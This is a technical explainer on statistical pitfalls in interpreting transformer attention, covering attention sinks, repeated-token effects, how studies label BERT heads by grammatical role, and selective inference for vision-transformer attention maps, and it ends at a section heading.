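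In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the proportion of attention, rather than the proportion of heads, in a model they trained themselves. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "attention sink" for tokens that receive high attention but carry little information, such as start markers, since high attention to an informative token may be useful. They also give a numerical rule: a sink must receive a large multiple of the average token's total attention, for example 1,000 times. But the attention weights from each query position sum to 1, so the average token always receives a total of exactly 1. No token can receive more than the number of query positions, so with a threshold of 1,000,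 a text of 500 tokens can't contain a sink, even if every head attends only to the first token.

### Why heads attend to a token with little information

The most common explanation for attention to the first token is that it lets a head do almost nothing. The softmax forces the head to attend somewhere, and a start token with a short value vector adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest in their example and the apostrophe's is the longest.

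Clark and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for BERT's separators in 2019. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators would barely affect BERT's predictions.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports this explanation. They added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. The gate lets a head produce almost no output, whichever tokens it attends to. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a less effective remedy, a learned sink separate from the text. Some heads moved most of their unused attention to the sink, but others kept using the first token.

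Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing is useful because it limits mixing. Each attention layer adds a weighted average of other tokens to a token's vector, and many rounds of averaging can make the vectors too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, the other tokens' vectors changed much more without the start token than with it. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters, and sinks were almost absent in those trained on 128-token texts but common in those trained on much longer ones. However, the gated models had almost no sink and performed slightly better than the ordinary ones, so models don't need a sink if they have another way to limit mixing.

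According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks in many current models begin with a few early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. These blocks give certain tokens extremely large vectors. The normalisation before the next attention layer then makes these vectors nearly identical, whatever the tokens were. Their keys are therefore almost constant across prompts, and heads whose queries align with those keys attend to these tokens regardless of meaning.

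Leaving out the start token can ruin a test. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with a start token always in first position. With the token present, 91% of the model's heads had a sink there, at a cut-off of 0.3. Without it, only 0.05% did, and the model's prediction error (its loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Attention patterns measured without the token therefore come from a model that no longer works properly. A model trained without a fixed start token had sinks on whatever token came first in 65% of its heads, with or without the start token.

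### How a run of copies becomes a sink

Repeating one word hundreds of times can make a language model produce unrelated text, and sometimes text from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues trace this failure to the mechanism behind attention sinks.

In Llama 2, attention to the first token arises in two stages. The queries and keys in the first attention layer make a token attend more to other tokens than to itself. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and its output differs from that of every later token. In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to this difference and add very large values to the first token's vector. Later layers attend to that vector.

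A long run of copies produces nearly the same output from the first attention layer as a single token does. Suppose that a prompt has five ordinary tokens followed by *n* copies of "the", and that a head gives the five tokens a total weight of *w* at the last copy. All copies have the same value vector *v*, so the head's output is

w × (average value of the five tokens) + (1 − w) × v.

If "the" were the only token in the text, the output would be exactly *v*. Under uniform attention, *w* is 5/(5 + *n*), which is 50% after 5 copies and 1% after 495. If a head gives the five ordinary tokens higher scores than "the", *w* takes a longer run to fall to the same level, but it still approaches zero because the scores have a fixed upper limit. Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds through all layers of a transformer.

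The proof requires that position affects only the queries and keys, as in the Llama models. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so copies of the same token have different value vectors and the theorem does not apply.

The researchers found sink neurons in four models, and the number of copies needed to trigger them varied widely (layers count from 0):

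| Model | Copies needed | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues picked those that contributed most to the start token's vector and set their output to zero. In all four models, this shortened the vectors of both the start token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons enlarge both. In this test they measured vector lengths, not attention. The evidence on attention comes from Llama 2, where copies of "the" received about as much attention in the intermediate layers as the first token of a normal sentence.

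They also tried a milder intervention, holding a sink neuron at its normal, inactive value at every position after the first. This stopped the failure in their examples. Across three models and five benchmarks, scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points, although Mistral's scores fell on all five.

The copies in such a run do receive extra attention, but not because a head matches a token to its earlier copy. The clearest evidence is that in Llama 2, the two different tokens "Sch" and "Com" also produced very large vectors in prompts without any repetition, because the same first-layer head handles both. Conversely, long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" did not produce sinks in that model. The behaviour of the first attention layer was also specific to Llama 2, so a researcher can't assume that the same tokens will have the same effect in other models.

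Changing the query token can distinguish token matching from an attention sink. After a long run of "the", a head that matches tokens should attend to the run more from another "the" than from an unrelated word such as "left". If the run is a sink, the head should attend to it heavily from both words. In that case, a first-token control is not enough, because the run itself has become the sink.

### The effect of repetition depends on the query position

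Much shorter runs can also have opposite effects at different positions. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang measured both attention and how likely a model was to produce the repeated noun next, either directly after the copies or at the end of the new clause.

Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20 in all three models tested. After the new clause, it typically rose and then fell. Wang tested this second case in 13 models, with 182 to 258 nouns per model, and the average probability peaked before 30 copies in 12 of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.22 after 3 copies and 0.07 after 30. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.058 after 10 copies and 0.042 after 30. The average also peaked before 30 copies in 30 of 42 further combinations of model, language and clause in Spanish, Chinese, German and French.

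Wang's main statistic makes the result look more uniform than this. For each noun, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies from 1 to 30, subtracts the probability at 30, and divides by the highest. The range includes 30, so the statistic can't be negative. If some nouns peak early and others late, its average will be above zero even when the overall curve never falls. This happened in SmolLM2-1.7B, where the average curve kept rising to 30 copies but the statistic still averaged 0.138 (95% interval 0.114 to 0.164). So the fact that all 13 intervals exclude zero is weak evidence for a decline.

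A comparison between two fixed numbers of copies avoids this problem, and its results were mixed. The table shows the probability at 3 copies minus the probability at 30, so a positive value means a decline:

| Model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.059 | 0.046 to 0.072 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.034 | 0.016 to 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | −0.005 to 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.015 | −0.022 to −0.009 |

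OLMo-2-7B's curve is consistent with the rise and fall because it peaks at 10 copies. But the table shows how much the answer depends on which two points a researcher compares.

These runs are far shorter than those that triggered sink neurons, and Wang does not claim the mechanism is the same. A sink may still affect the attention figures. The published totals for the copies equal the average per copy times N − 1, so they seem to leave out one of the *N* copies. If the missing copy is the first one, and the model adds no start token, it is also the first token of the text and the most likely sink.

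### Shares that sum to 1

A drop in attention to a sink can make a head appear to prefer an earlier copy, just as a drop in attention to the current token can. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.80 of its attention in the control prompt and 0.70 in the test prompt. The total weight on all other tokens then rises from 0.20 to 0.30. If each of them rises in proportion, an earlier copy that had a weight of 0.02 now has 0.03. The head attends to the earlier copy 50% more, but its preference for that copy over tokens other than the first has not changed.

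A drop of 0.54 in the first token's score is enough to produce this, with every other score unchanged. If it happened in all eight sentences of the earlier test, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 1/256. Because of the coin toss, we could conclude that repetition changed the head's attention, but not that the head favours the earlier copy.

The opposite error is also possible. If the sink rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the target stays at 0.02, the target's share of the remaining attention doubles from 10% to 20%. A test on the target's raw weight would find no difference.

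### Three remedies and their costs

One correction is to drop the sink and renormalise, dividing the target's weight by the total weight outside the sink, as in the earlier correction for attention to the current token. In the first example, 0.02/0.20 and 0.03/0.30 both give 0.10, so the false effect disappears. Clark and colleagues used a simple version when they found which word each BERT head attended to most, ignoring the separators and the start marker.

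Rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 magnifies noise in a head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink. If the target's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its rescaled weight rises from 10% to 20%, although only a thousandth of the head's attention has moved. Rounding adds to the problem. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the two values closest to 0.99 are 0.988 and 0.992, so subtracting the sink's weight from 1 gives either 0.012 or 0.008, and the first is 50% larger than the second. It is safer to add up the other weights directly, and safer still to compute them in 32-bit precision.

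Renormalising can also hide a real response. Suppose a head gives 95% of its non-sink attention to the target in both prompts, but its total non-sink attention rises from 0.05 in the first prompt to 0.80 in the second. The target's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.76, but the renormalised value stays at 0.95. For a head like the one that responds to apostrophes, this switch away from the sink may be the main thing to measure.

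**Log-ratios.** The researcher picks a comparison token in the same prompt and takes the logarithm of the target's weight divided by that token's weight. Both weights have the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

ln(w_target / w_comparison) = s_target − s_comparison.

The sink's score does not appear in the comparison, so changing it has no effect, provided the sink is not one of the tokens compared. The log-odds of the target, ln(w/(1 − w)), compare the target with all other tokens, including the sink, so they would still rise by 0.42 in the first example.

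The table applies the measures to three cases. The comparison token starts with half the target's weight and changes in proportion to the other non-target, non-sink tokens:

| Sink weight | Target weight | Renormalised target | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 10% → 10% | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 10% → 20% | 0.69 → 1.50 |
| 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 10% → 20% | 0.69 → 1.50 |

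The log-ratio is the same in the last two cases, even though the head gives the target ten times as much attention in one as in the other. It also rises when the comparison token's weight falls, which looks like a preference for the target. Averaging the logarithms of several comparison tokens' weights reduces this risk, but tiny weights then have a large influence, and a weight rounded to zero makes the ratio undefined.

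Using the scores from before the softmax avoids those zeros. A single score has no meaning by itself, because adding 5 to every score at a query position changes none of the attention weights. A target score of 7 in one prompt and 2 in another may therefore describe identical attention. Subtracting the score of a comparison token, or the average score of several, solves this and gives the log-ratio again without the rounding. A large difference in scores can still involve a negligible amount of attention if the sink takes nearly all of it.

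For the eight-sentence test, the difference in scores between the earlier name and the other non-sink tokens is the most direct measure of preference. The researcher should choose this measure and decide which tokens count as sinks before looking at the data, and should also report the raw weights on the earlier name and the sink. If the score difference is large but the earlier name's weight is 0.001, the head prefers that name but hardly attends to it.

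## Assigning roles to the heads of BERT

A program can find repeated tokens by comparing token IDs, but grammatical relations are harder to define as target sets, because a verb's subject can be almost any distance from the verb. In 2019, several research groups looked for heads that follow such relations, and in 2021 another group labelled heads using a series of hypothesis tests. Researchers still use the labelling rules from these studies.

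All of them rely on dependency relations, which link every word in a sentence except one to the word it depends on. In "Anna ate the apple", "Anna" (the subject) and "apple" (the direct object) depend on "ate", and "the" depends on "apple".

### Beating a fixed distance

Clark and colleagues used each of BERT's 144 heads to predict which word a given word is related to. The prediction was the other word that received the most attention from the given word, ignoring the separators and the start marker. If a word consisted of several tokens, they added up the attention to its tokens and averaged the attention from them. They then counted how often each head's predictions matched the relations in a standard collection of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

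A head can be accurate just by always attending to the word a fixed distance away. English determiners such as "the" often come directly before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the next word would find the right noun for 51.7% of determiners. The fixed-offset baseline measures this accuracy by always predicting the word at the distance that is right most often for the relation. For direct objects, this is two words to the left. In "Anna ate the apple", the baseline correctly predicts "ate" for "apple", but in "Anna ate the red apple" it predicts "the".

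The table shows some of the accuracies that Clark and colleagues reported, in percent. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset | Minimum accuracy where the offset is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle ("up" in "gave up") | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
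| Noun before a noun ("stock" in "stock market") | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |

For direct objects, the offset is right 40% of the time. Even if the head is right in all of those cases, the other 46.8 points of its accuracy must come from the 60% where the offset is wrong, so the head is right in at least 78% of them. The particle head beats its baseline by only 7.7 points, but the baseline leaves little room for improvement, and the head is right in at least 90% of the cases the baseline gets wrong.

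In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) turned the comparison into a rule. They studied translation models with 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than that of the best fixed offset. Under this rule, the subject head in the table above would count as syntactic and the particle head would not, although the subject head may be right on only a quarter of the exceptions.

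The rule is also ambiguous, since "10% higher" could mean 10 percentage points or 10% of the baseline. For one English-Russian model, the best head found the verb for an adverb 52% of the time, compared with 46% for the offset. The gain is 6 percentage points, or 13% of the baseline. Of the 16 accuracies that Voita and colleagues list for English-Russian models, three pass under only one reading, all of them for adverbs.

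Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the comparison on the larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and on a related model, RoBERTa. They used a different set of English sentences and counted a guess as correct whichever of the two words depended on the other. The studies agree closely on which relations heads follow best (accuracies are for the best head and the best offset, in percent):

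| Relation | Clark and colleagues, BERT-base | Voita and colleagues, English-Russian news model | Htut and colleagues, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 78 / 41 | 86.4 / 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 52 / 35 | 60.7 / 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 82 / 72 | 84.0 / 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 / 40.2 | 52 / 46 | 62.6 / 57.6 |

The large margin for direct objects in three different models is better evidence than a small p-value from any one of them would be. Neither BERT study found a head that handles grammar in general. Across all relations, the best head in BERT-base was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

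### The best of many heads

For each relation, the researchers reported the accuracy of the best of many heads, which they picked using the same sentences they used to measure it. This matters little for common relations but can matter a lot for rare ones. For clauses that serve as subjects, as in "What she said surprised me", all the accuracies Htut and colleagues report are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the data contained only 27 examples. After further training on a task about meaning, the best head's accuracy on these clauses rose from 48.1% to 63.0%, or from 13 correct clauses to 17. Htut and colleagues cite this rise as evidence that such training helps heads follow long-distance relations. Four more correct clauses add little evidence for that conclusion, though a rise from 26.6% to 34.5% on another type of clause also supports it.

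A version of BERT with random weights shows how much luck can raise the best head's score. Its best head got 22.2% of the clausal subjects right, compared with 12.9% of direct objects, as one might expect when the best of 384 heads is chosen on so few examples. Choosing the head on half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

Attention heads may also score better on English than on other languages because English word order is rigid. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, using a multilingual BERT and 18 languages. They built a full dependency tree from each head's attention and compared it with a baseline that links neighbouring words. The best head recovered 53% of the links in Czech and 47% in English, while the baseline recovered 40% and 36%. In French, Italian and Chinese,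 the best of 144 heads beat the baseline by only one point, which is too little to show that it tracks grammar. However, the same head came first in seven languages, which is unlikely to be luck, even though the sentences were translations of each other and so not independent.

Beating a fixed-offset baseline shows only that a head does more than attend at a fixed distance. A head that always attended from a noun to the nearest verb before it would pick "ate" in both sentences about the apple, using only information about which words are verbs. Clark and colleagues used stronger baselines when they tested whether heads link a phrase such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. The best head was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention and 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word. But a set of four simple rules, applied in order,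 was right 69% of the time.

### One score for every role

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers used a different criterion for each role and relied on averages without testing them. They proposed a single score for all roles:

score = (mean weight on the target set) / (mean weight on all tokens).

Because the weights from one position sum to 1, the mean weight on all *T* tokens is always 1/T. For a target set of *k* tokens with an attention share of *a*, the score is therefore

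a × T / k,

which is the attention share divided by its level under uniform attention. In a 60-token input, a head that gives 25% of its attention to five target tokens has a score of 0.25 × 60/5 = 3.

Each of the four roles has a target set, the tokens a head with that role should attend to. For a *local* head, these are the current token and the two on each side. A *syntactic* head should attend to words with a grammatical relation to the current one, a *delimiter* head to the separators and the start marker, and a *block* head to all tokens in the same sentence.

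Pande and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT-base and then trained it further on four tasks, giving four models with 144 heads each. One task is to judge the sentiment of a single text, and the other three involve pairs of texts. For each task, they computed the scores of every head on 1,000 inputs. The null hypothesis was that a head's mean score for a role is at most 3. They tested it with the statistic

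z = (mean score − 3) / (standard deviation / √1,000),

and gave the head the role if the one-tailed p-value was below 0.05. A head could have several roles, since each had its own test.

The test uses each input, rather than each token, as the unit of analysis, which avoids treating thousands of related tokens as independent. Requiring a minimum effect, rather than any departure from uniform attention, is also sensible, because with 1,000 inputs even a trivial preference would be statistically significant.

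Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. On average over the four tasks, about 73% of heads were delimiter heads, and 9% had no role. About 71% of syntactic heads were also local, ranging from 42% to 89% across tasks. The rank correlation between local and syntactic scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

### What a score of 3 requires

The same threshold sets very different standards for different roles. For a 60-token input with two sentences of about 30 tokens each, the requirements are:

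| Target set | Tokens | Attention share needed for a score of 3 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject of a verb | 1 | 5% | 60 |
| Both separators and the start marker | 3 | 15% | 20 |
| Local window | 5 | 25% | 12 |
| Same sentence | 30 | 150% | 2 |

A head can qualify as a subject head even if it gives the subject 5% of its attention and another word 50%. Voita and colleagues' rule counts a prediction as correct only if the subject receives the largest weight. The delimiter role requires only 15% of a head's attention. Unsurprisingly, most heads qualify, since separators alone receive more than half of the attention in BERT's middle layers.

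Low requirements also help explain why some heads have many roles. In a finer analysis, Pande and colleagues split the four roles into nine, and one head in the model for question answering had eight of them. In a 60-token input, a head needs to give 15% of its attention to the delimiters, 10% to the two tokens before the current one and 10% to the two after it. It also needs to give 5% to a grammatically related word, which is often one of those neighbours. About 35% to 40% of a head's attention could therefore be enough for most of the nine roles, and the rest could go anywhere.

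Pande and colleagues describe a score of 3 as three times as much attention inside the target set as outside it. This is roughly true only for small target sets, because the score's denominator includes the target set. If the target set contains a quarter of the tokens, a score of 3 means that it receives 75% of the attention, so the average weight inside is nine times the average weight outside.

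### Block heads above the ceiling

The last row of the table is a problem for the published results. Suppose that an input consists of two sentences with *a* and *b* tokens, so that T = a + b, and that a head gives all its attention to the current sentence. It scores T/a at each of the *a* positions in the first sentence and T/b at each of the *b* positions in the second. The average over all positions is

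(a × T/a + b × T/b) / T = 2,

however the text divides between the two sentences. Allowing for two separators and a start marker raises this to about 2.1 for a 60-token input. Even a perfect block head should therefore fail a test that requires a mean above 3. Yet Pande and colleagues found block heads in all three tasks with pairs of texts. In one of them, the paraphrase task MRPC, there were block heads in every layer.

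The paper does not state how it averages the scores within an input. Averaging each sentence separately and then taking the mean of the two results would give tokens in the shorter sentence more weight. For sentences of 12 and 48 tokens, a perfect block head would then score (60/12 + 60/48)/2 = 3.1. But its score would exceed 3 only if one sentence were almost four times as long as the other, which is probably not typical of possible paraphrases.

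Padding could also explain the result. Programs often extend short inputs to a common length with blank tokens that receive no attention. If the length *T* in the formula included these blanks, padding a 50-token input to 128 tokens would multiply every score by 2.56. A perfect block head would score about 5.1, and one that gave 60% of its attention to its own sentence would score about 3.1. The threshold would also be too easy to pass for every other role. The paper doesn't mention padding, so this is only a possibility. Pande and colleagues made their code public, so readers can check how it averages positions and counts tokens before relying on the block labels.

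They found that, in the last four layers, further training on a task reduced the average delimiter score and raised the average block score, and they concluded that these layers specialise in attending to the current sentence. But when the separators lose attention, the other tokens gain it, so the block score would rise even in a head with no preference between the two sentences.

### Where the threshold came from

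Pande and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of threshold is partly subjective. They took the mean of all the scores, about 2.8, and rounded it up to 3. Rounding makes the threshold less sensitive to the particular sample, since any mean between 2 and 3 would have given the same result. But because the threshold depends on the mean, the test compares each head's score with those of other heads and roles. If every score were twice as high, the mean would be 5.6, the threshold would be 6, and mostly the same heads would pass.

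The average also mixes roles whose scores have very different ranges. If the mean scores were 7 for delimiters, 2 for local attention, 1.2 for syntax and 1 for blocks (invented numbers), the overall mean would be 2.8. Heavy attention to delimiters would raise the standard for the other three roles.

Pande and colleagues cite the small number of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95 as further support for their threshold. But this clear split mainly reflects the number of inputs, because with 1,000 inputs almost any threshold would produce one. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√1,000 = 0.095, and the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.95 only if the head's average is between 2.84 and 3.16. With 16 inputs, the same range would run from 1.77 to 4.23 and include many more heads.

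It also means that the p-value hardly affects which heads get a label. Under the same assumption, the test is equivalent to labelling every head with an average above 3.16. To show why averages are unreliable, Pande and colleagues present a head that fails the test although its average exceeds 3. Unless its scores vary much more than assumed here, its average must be only slightly above 3. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would affect every head with an average between 2.16 and 3.16, a range more than six times as wide as the 0.16 that the test adds to the threshold. Readers would learn more from the number of labelled heads at several thresholds, or from each head's mean score with a confidence interval.

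For the same reason, the lack of a correction for multiple tests does little harm. Four roles, four tasks and 144 heads give 2,304 tests, or 2,160 without the block role for the single-text task, where it has no meaning. A Bonferroni correction for 2,304 tests would raise the cut-off for the average from 3.16 to 3.39. Splitting the roles into nine gives up to 5,184 tests, which would raise the cut-off only to 3.41. A bigger limitation is that all four models start from the same training run.

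### Local heads that look syntactic

The large overlap between local and syntactic heads follows almost directly from how the score is calculated. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the previous token, and that token is the current token's grammatical partner in 20% of cases. In a 60-token input with one partner per word, the head scores 60 when the previous token is the partner and 0 otherwise. Its mean syntactic score is 12, four times the threshold, even though its attention doesn't depend on grammar.

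A much less focused head can pass too. If a head gives 10% of its attention to each of the five tokens in the local window, its local score is 0.5 × 60/5 = 6. If the partner is one of those tokens in 60% of cases, the syntactic score is at least 0.6 × 0.1 × 60 = 3.6. The 2019 studies would have ruled out both heads, because their baseline was the best fixed distance. Pande and colleagues compared every role with uniform attention instead, which put the roles on a common scale but allowed heads like these to pass.

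They attribute the overlap to the same cause, that many related words are close together, and they see it as a reason why models restricted to local attention can still perform well. That interpretation is reasonable if "syntactic" means only that a head's attention often falls on related words. Such attention doesn't show that the head finds those words by their grammatical relation.

The local and syntactic scores also correlate because heads differ in how much attention they give the separators, and this would happen even if the two target sets never overlapped. A head that gives the separators 95% of its attention has little left for nearby words or grammatical partners, so it scores low on both, while a head that gives them 5% can score high on both. Recomputing the correlations after removing the separators and rescaling the other weights would show how much of each remains.

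### Separating grammar from distance

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs sentences in which the grammatical relation changes but the distance doesn't. These two sentences have that property, if each word and the comma is one token:

- "Today the lamp near the chair is broken"
- "Near the lamp, the chair is broken"

The two sentences differ only in their first and fourth tokens. In both, "lamp" is the third token, "chair" the sixth and "is" the seventh, but the subject is "lamp" in the first sentence and "chair" in the second. The ending suits either noun, which matters because BERT's heads can also attend to later words.

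For each sentence, the researcher takes the logarithm of the weight from "is" to "lamp" divided by the weight from "is" to "chair". As in the previous section, this ratio is unaffected by how much attention goes to a sink. The measurement is the value in the first sentence minus the value in the second. The table shows it for three invented heads:

| Head | "Today …": lamp / chair | "Near …": lamp / chair | Difference |
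|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous word | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0 |
| Attends to the subject | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 2.77 |
| Affected by both | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.60 | 1.79 |

A head that attends to a fixed distance, the nearest noun, or the first noun gets a difference of zero. A general preference for the word "lamp" also cancels out. The third head gives more attention to "chair" in both sentences, so if we counted its most-attended words, we would find the subject in only one of them. The difference still shows that grammar affects its attention.

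Each pair of sentences gives one number, and the researcher can apply the sign-flip test to the numbers from a set of pairs with different nouns, verbs and prepositions. There is no coin toss here, so the test relies on the symmetry assumption. The researcher should also set a minimum size for the difference before looking at the results. A difference of 0.69, for example, means the ratio of the two weights doubles when "lamp" becomes the subject.

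In both sentences, the noun that is not the subject comes right after "near the", so a head could still pass without tracking subjects if it avoided nouns that follow a preposition. Sentences such as "The lamp that the boy broke is old" test this, because "boy" is closer to "is" than "lamp" but is neither the subject of "is" nor preceded by a preposition. A head that passes on several such constructions is much more likely to track subjects than one that passes on only one.

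A matched analysis of ordinary text, like the one for repeated tokens, is a rougher alternative. The researcher pairs each verb whose subject is, say, four words back with another verb where the word four back is a noun but not the subject.

### Later work on grammatical heads

*Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) tests whether verbs attend more to distant objects when a model receives information about grammatical structure along with each word's position. However, it measures this only on sentence pairs that the new model judges correctly and the ordinary model gets wrong. The change in attention may be smaller on other sentences. The measurement also averages over all heads, so it can't be used to identify the role of any one head.

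Other studies change heads instead of just labelling them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of heads in a small Gemma model that help link a word such as "what" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. Amplifying these heads by 50% raised the model's accuracy on a test of sentence meaning from 52.3% to 54.9%. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes switching off one component at a time while a model transforms sentences. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was indispensable.

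Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had used the 10% rule to label as subject heads. Their 48 sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits only the flower and "made" only the bed. They forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model continues as if the correct noun were the subject and 0 as if the other noun were. The model therefore still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

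## Testing a region because the attention map highlighted it

In the studies of BERT, researchers chose a grammatical relation first and then looked for heads that follow it. Often, though, a researcher first notices that an attention map highlights part of an input and then tests whether that part is unusual. A test on the same input is biased, because the researcher would not have picked that part if it had looked ordinary.

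The bias can be large. Suppose an image is 256 pixels of pure noise, divided into 64 patches of four pixels. If a researcher picks the brightest patch and runs an ordinary test of whether its brightness differs from the rest, the p-value will be below 0.05 in about 80% of such images (1 − 0.975⁶⁴).

Statisticians call this double dipping or circular analysis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a common definition, "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". Some forms are hard to spot. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an imaginary study that finds no overall change in neurons' activity and then groups the neurons by how active they were at the start. The neurons that started low seem to become more active, but this would happen even if their first measurement was low only because of noise. Similarly, a researcher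 who keeps only the heads that attend little to the target in the control prompts will tend to find that those heads attend to it more in the test prompts.

### A p-value that allows for the selection

*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for image regions selected using the model's own attention map. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. To get one attention map per image, Shiraishi and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads in each layer and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. They then take the weights from the position that the model uses for classification and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The attention region is the set of pixels that score above a threshold, 0.6 in their experiments.

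The test models each pixel's brightness as an unknown true value plus normally distributed noise. The null hypothesis is that the average true brightness is the same inside and outside the attention region. The test statistic, *z*, is the difference between the two observed averages divided by its standard error.

Suppose a 256-pixel image has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attention region covers 16 pixels. The difference in mean brightness between the region and the rest of the image has a standard error of √(1/16 + 1/240) = 0.258. If the region is brighter by 0.65, *z* is 2.52 and the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. This "naive" p-value would be correct if the researcher had chosen the region before seeing the image.

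Selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such choices, compares the observed *z* only with images that would have led to the same region. For this example, the calculation has four steps:

1. Change the difference in average brightness and keep everything else about the image fixed. This means brightening all 16 pixels in the region by one amount and darkening the other 240 by another. The resulting images form a line, with one image for each value of *z*.
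2. Run the transformer on images along this line and find the attention region of each.
3. Note the values of *z* for which the region contains exactly the same pixels as in the original image.
4. Take the standard normal distribution, discard all other values of *z*, and compute what share of the remaining probability lies at least as far from zero as the observed 2.52.

After step 4, *z* follows a truncated normal distribution. If the same region appears only for values between 2.2 and 3.4, that interval has probability 0.0136 before truncation, of which 0.0055 lies above 2.52. The selective p-value is therefore 0.0055/0.0136, or about 0.41. If the same region appears for every value from −3 to 5, the selection hardly depends on the difference in brightness, and the selective p-value is 0.010, close to the naive p-value.

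Earlier methods for other image networks could calculate the permitted range exactly because those networks are made of linear pieces. Attention isn't, so Shiraishi and colleagues search along the line in steps of 0.0001 to 0.2, with smaller steps where a pixel's score is close to the threshold. They prove that the error in the p-value disappears as the smallest step shrinks and the search range grows. However, the proof requires knowing how fast the attention scores can change. They estimate this with rules of thumb and say it is unclear whether these work for every transformer.

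### Brain scans and simulated images

Shiraishi and colleagues trained a vision transformer to distinguish brain scans with tumours from those without. In one scan with a tumour, the naive and selective p-values for the attention region were both 0.000. In a scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was again 0.000, but the selective one was 0.801. Both regions would therefore have been significant under the naive test.

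A single scan can't show how often a test goes wrong, so the paper also reports simulations using images of pure noise, with 64 to 4,096 pixels, and models with 53,000 to 12.7 million parameters. The selective test kept the false positive rate at 5% in all settings, but the naive test did not. The Bonferroni correction kept the rate below 5% but had much less power, because it must allow for every possible region. A 256-pixel image has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so *z* would have to exceed about 19 to be significant.

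A permutation test, which shuffled the pixels 1,000 times and ran the model on each shuffled image, also had too many false positives. The test assumes that every arrangement of the pixels is equally likely. That is true of independent noise, but in some simulations neighbouring pixels had similar noise, and shuffling destroys this similarity.

The selective test requires the variance of the noise and its correlations between pixels, which must be known or estimated from other data. In simulations with independent noise, estimating the variance from the tested image did no harm. Shiraishi and colleagues also tried five kinds of nearly normal noise. The error rate was slightly too high for three and too low for one. For the fifth, a normal distribution with a longer tail on one side, the test did not control the error rate.

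### A claim about brightness

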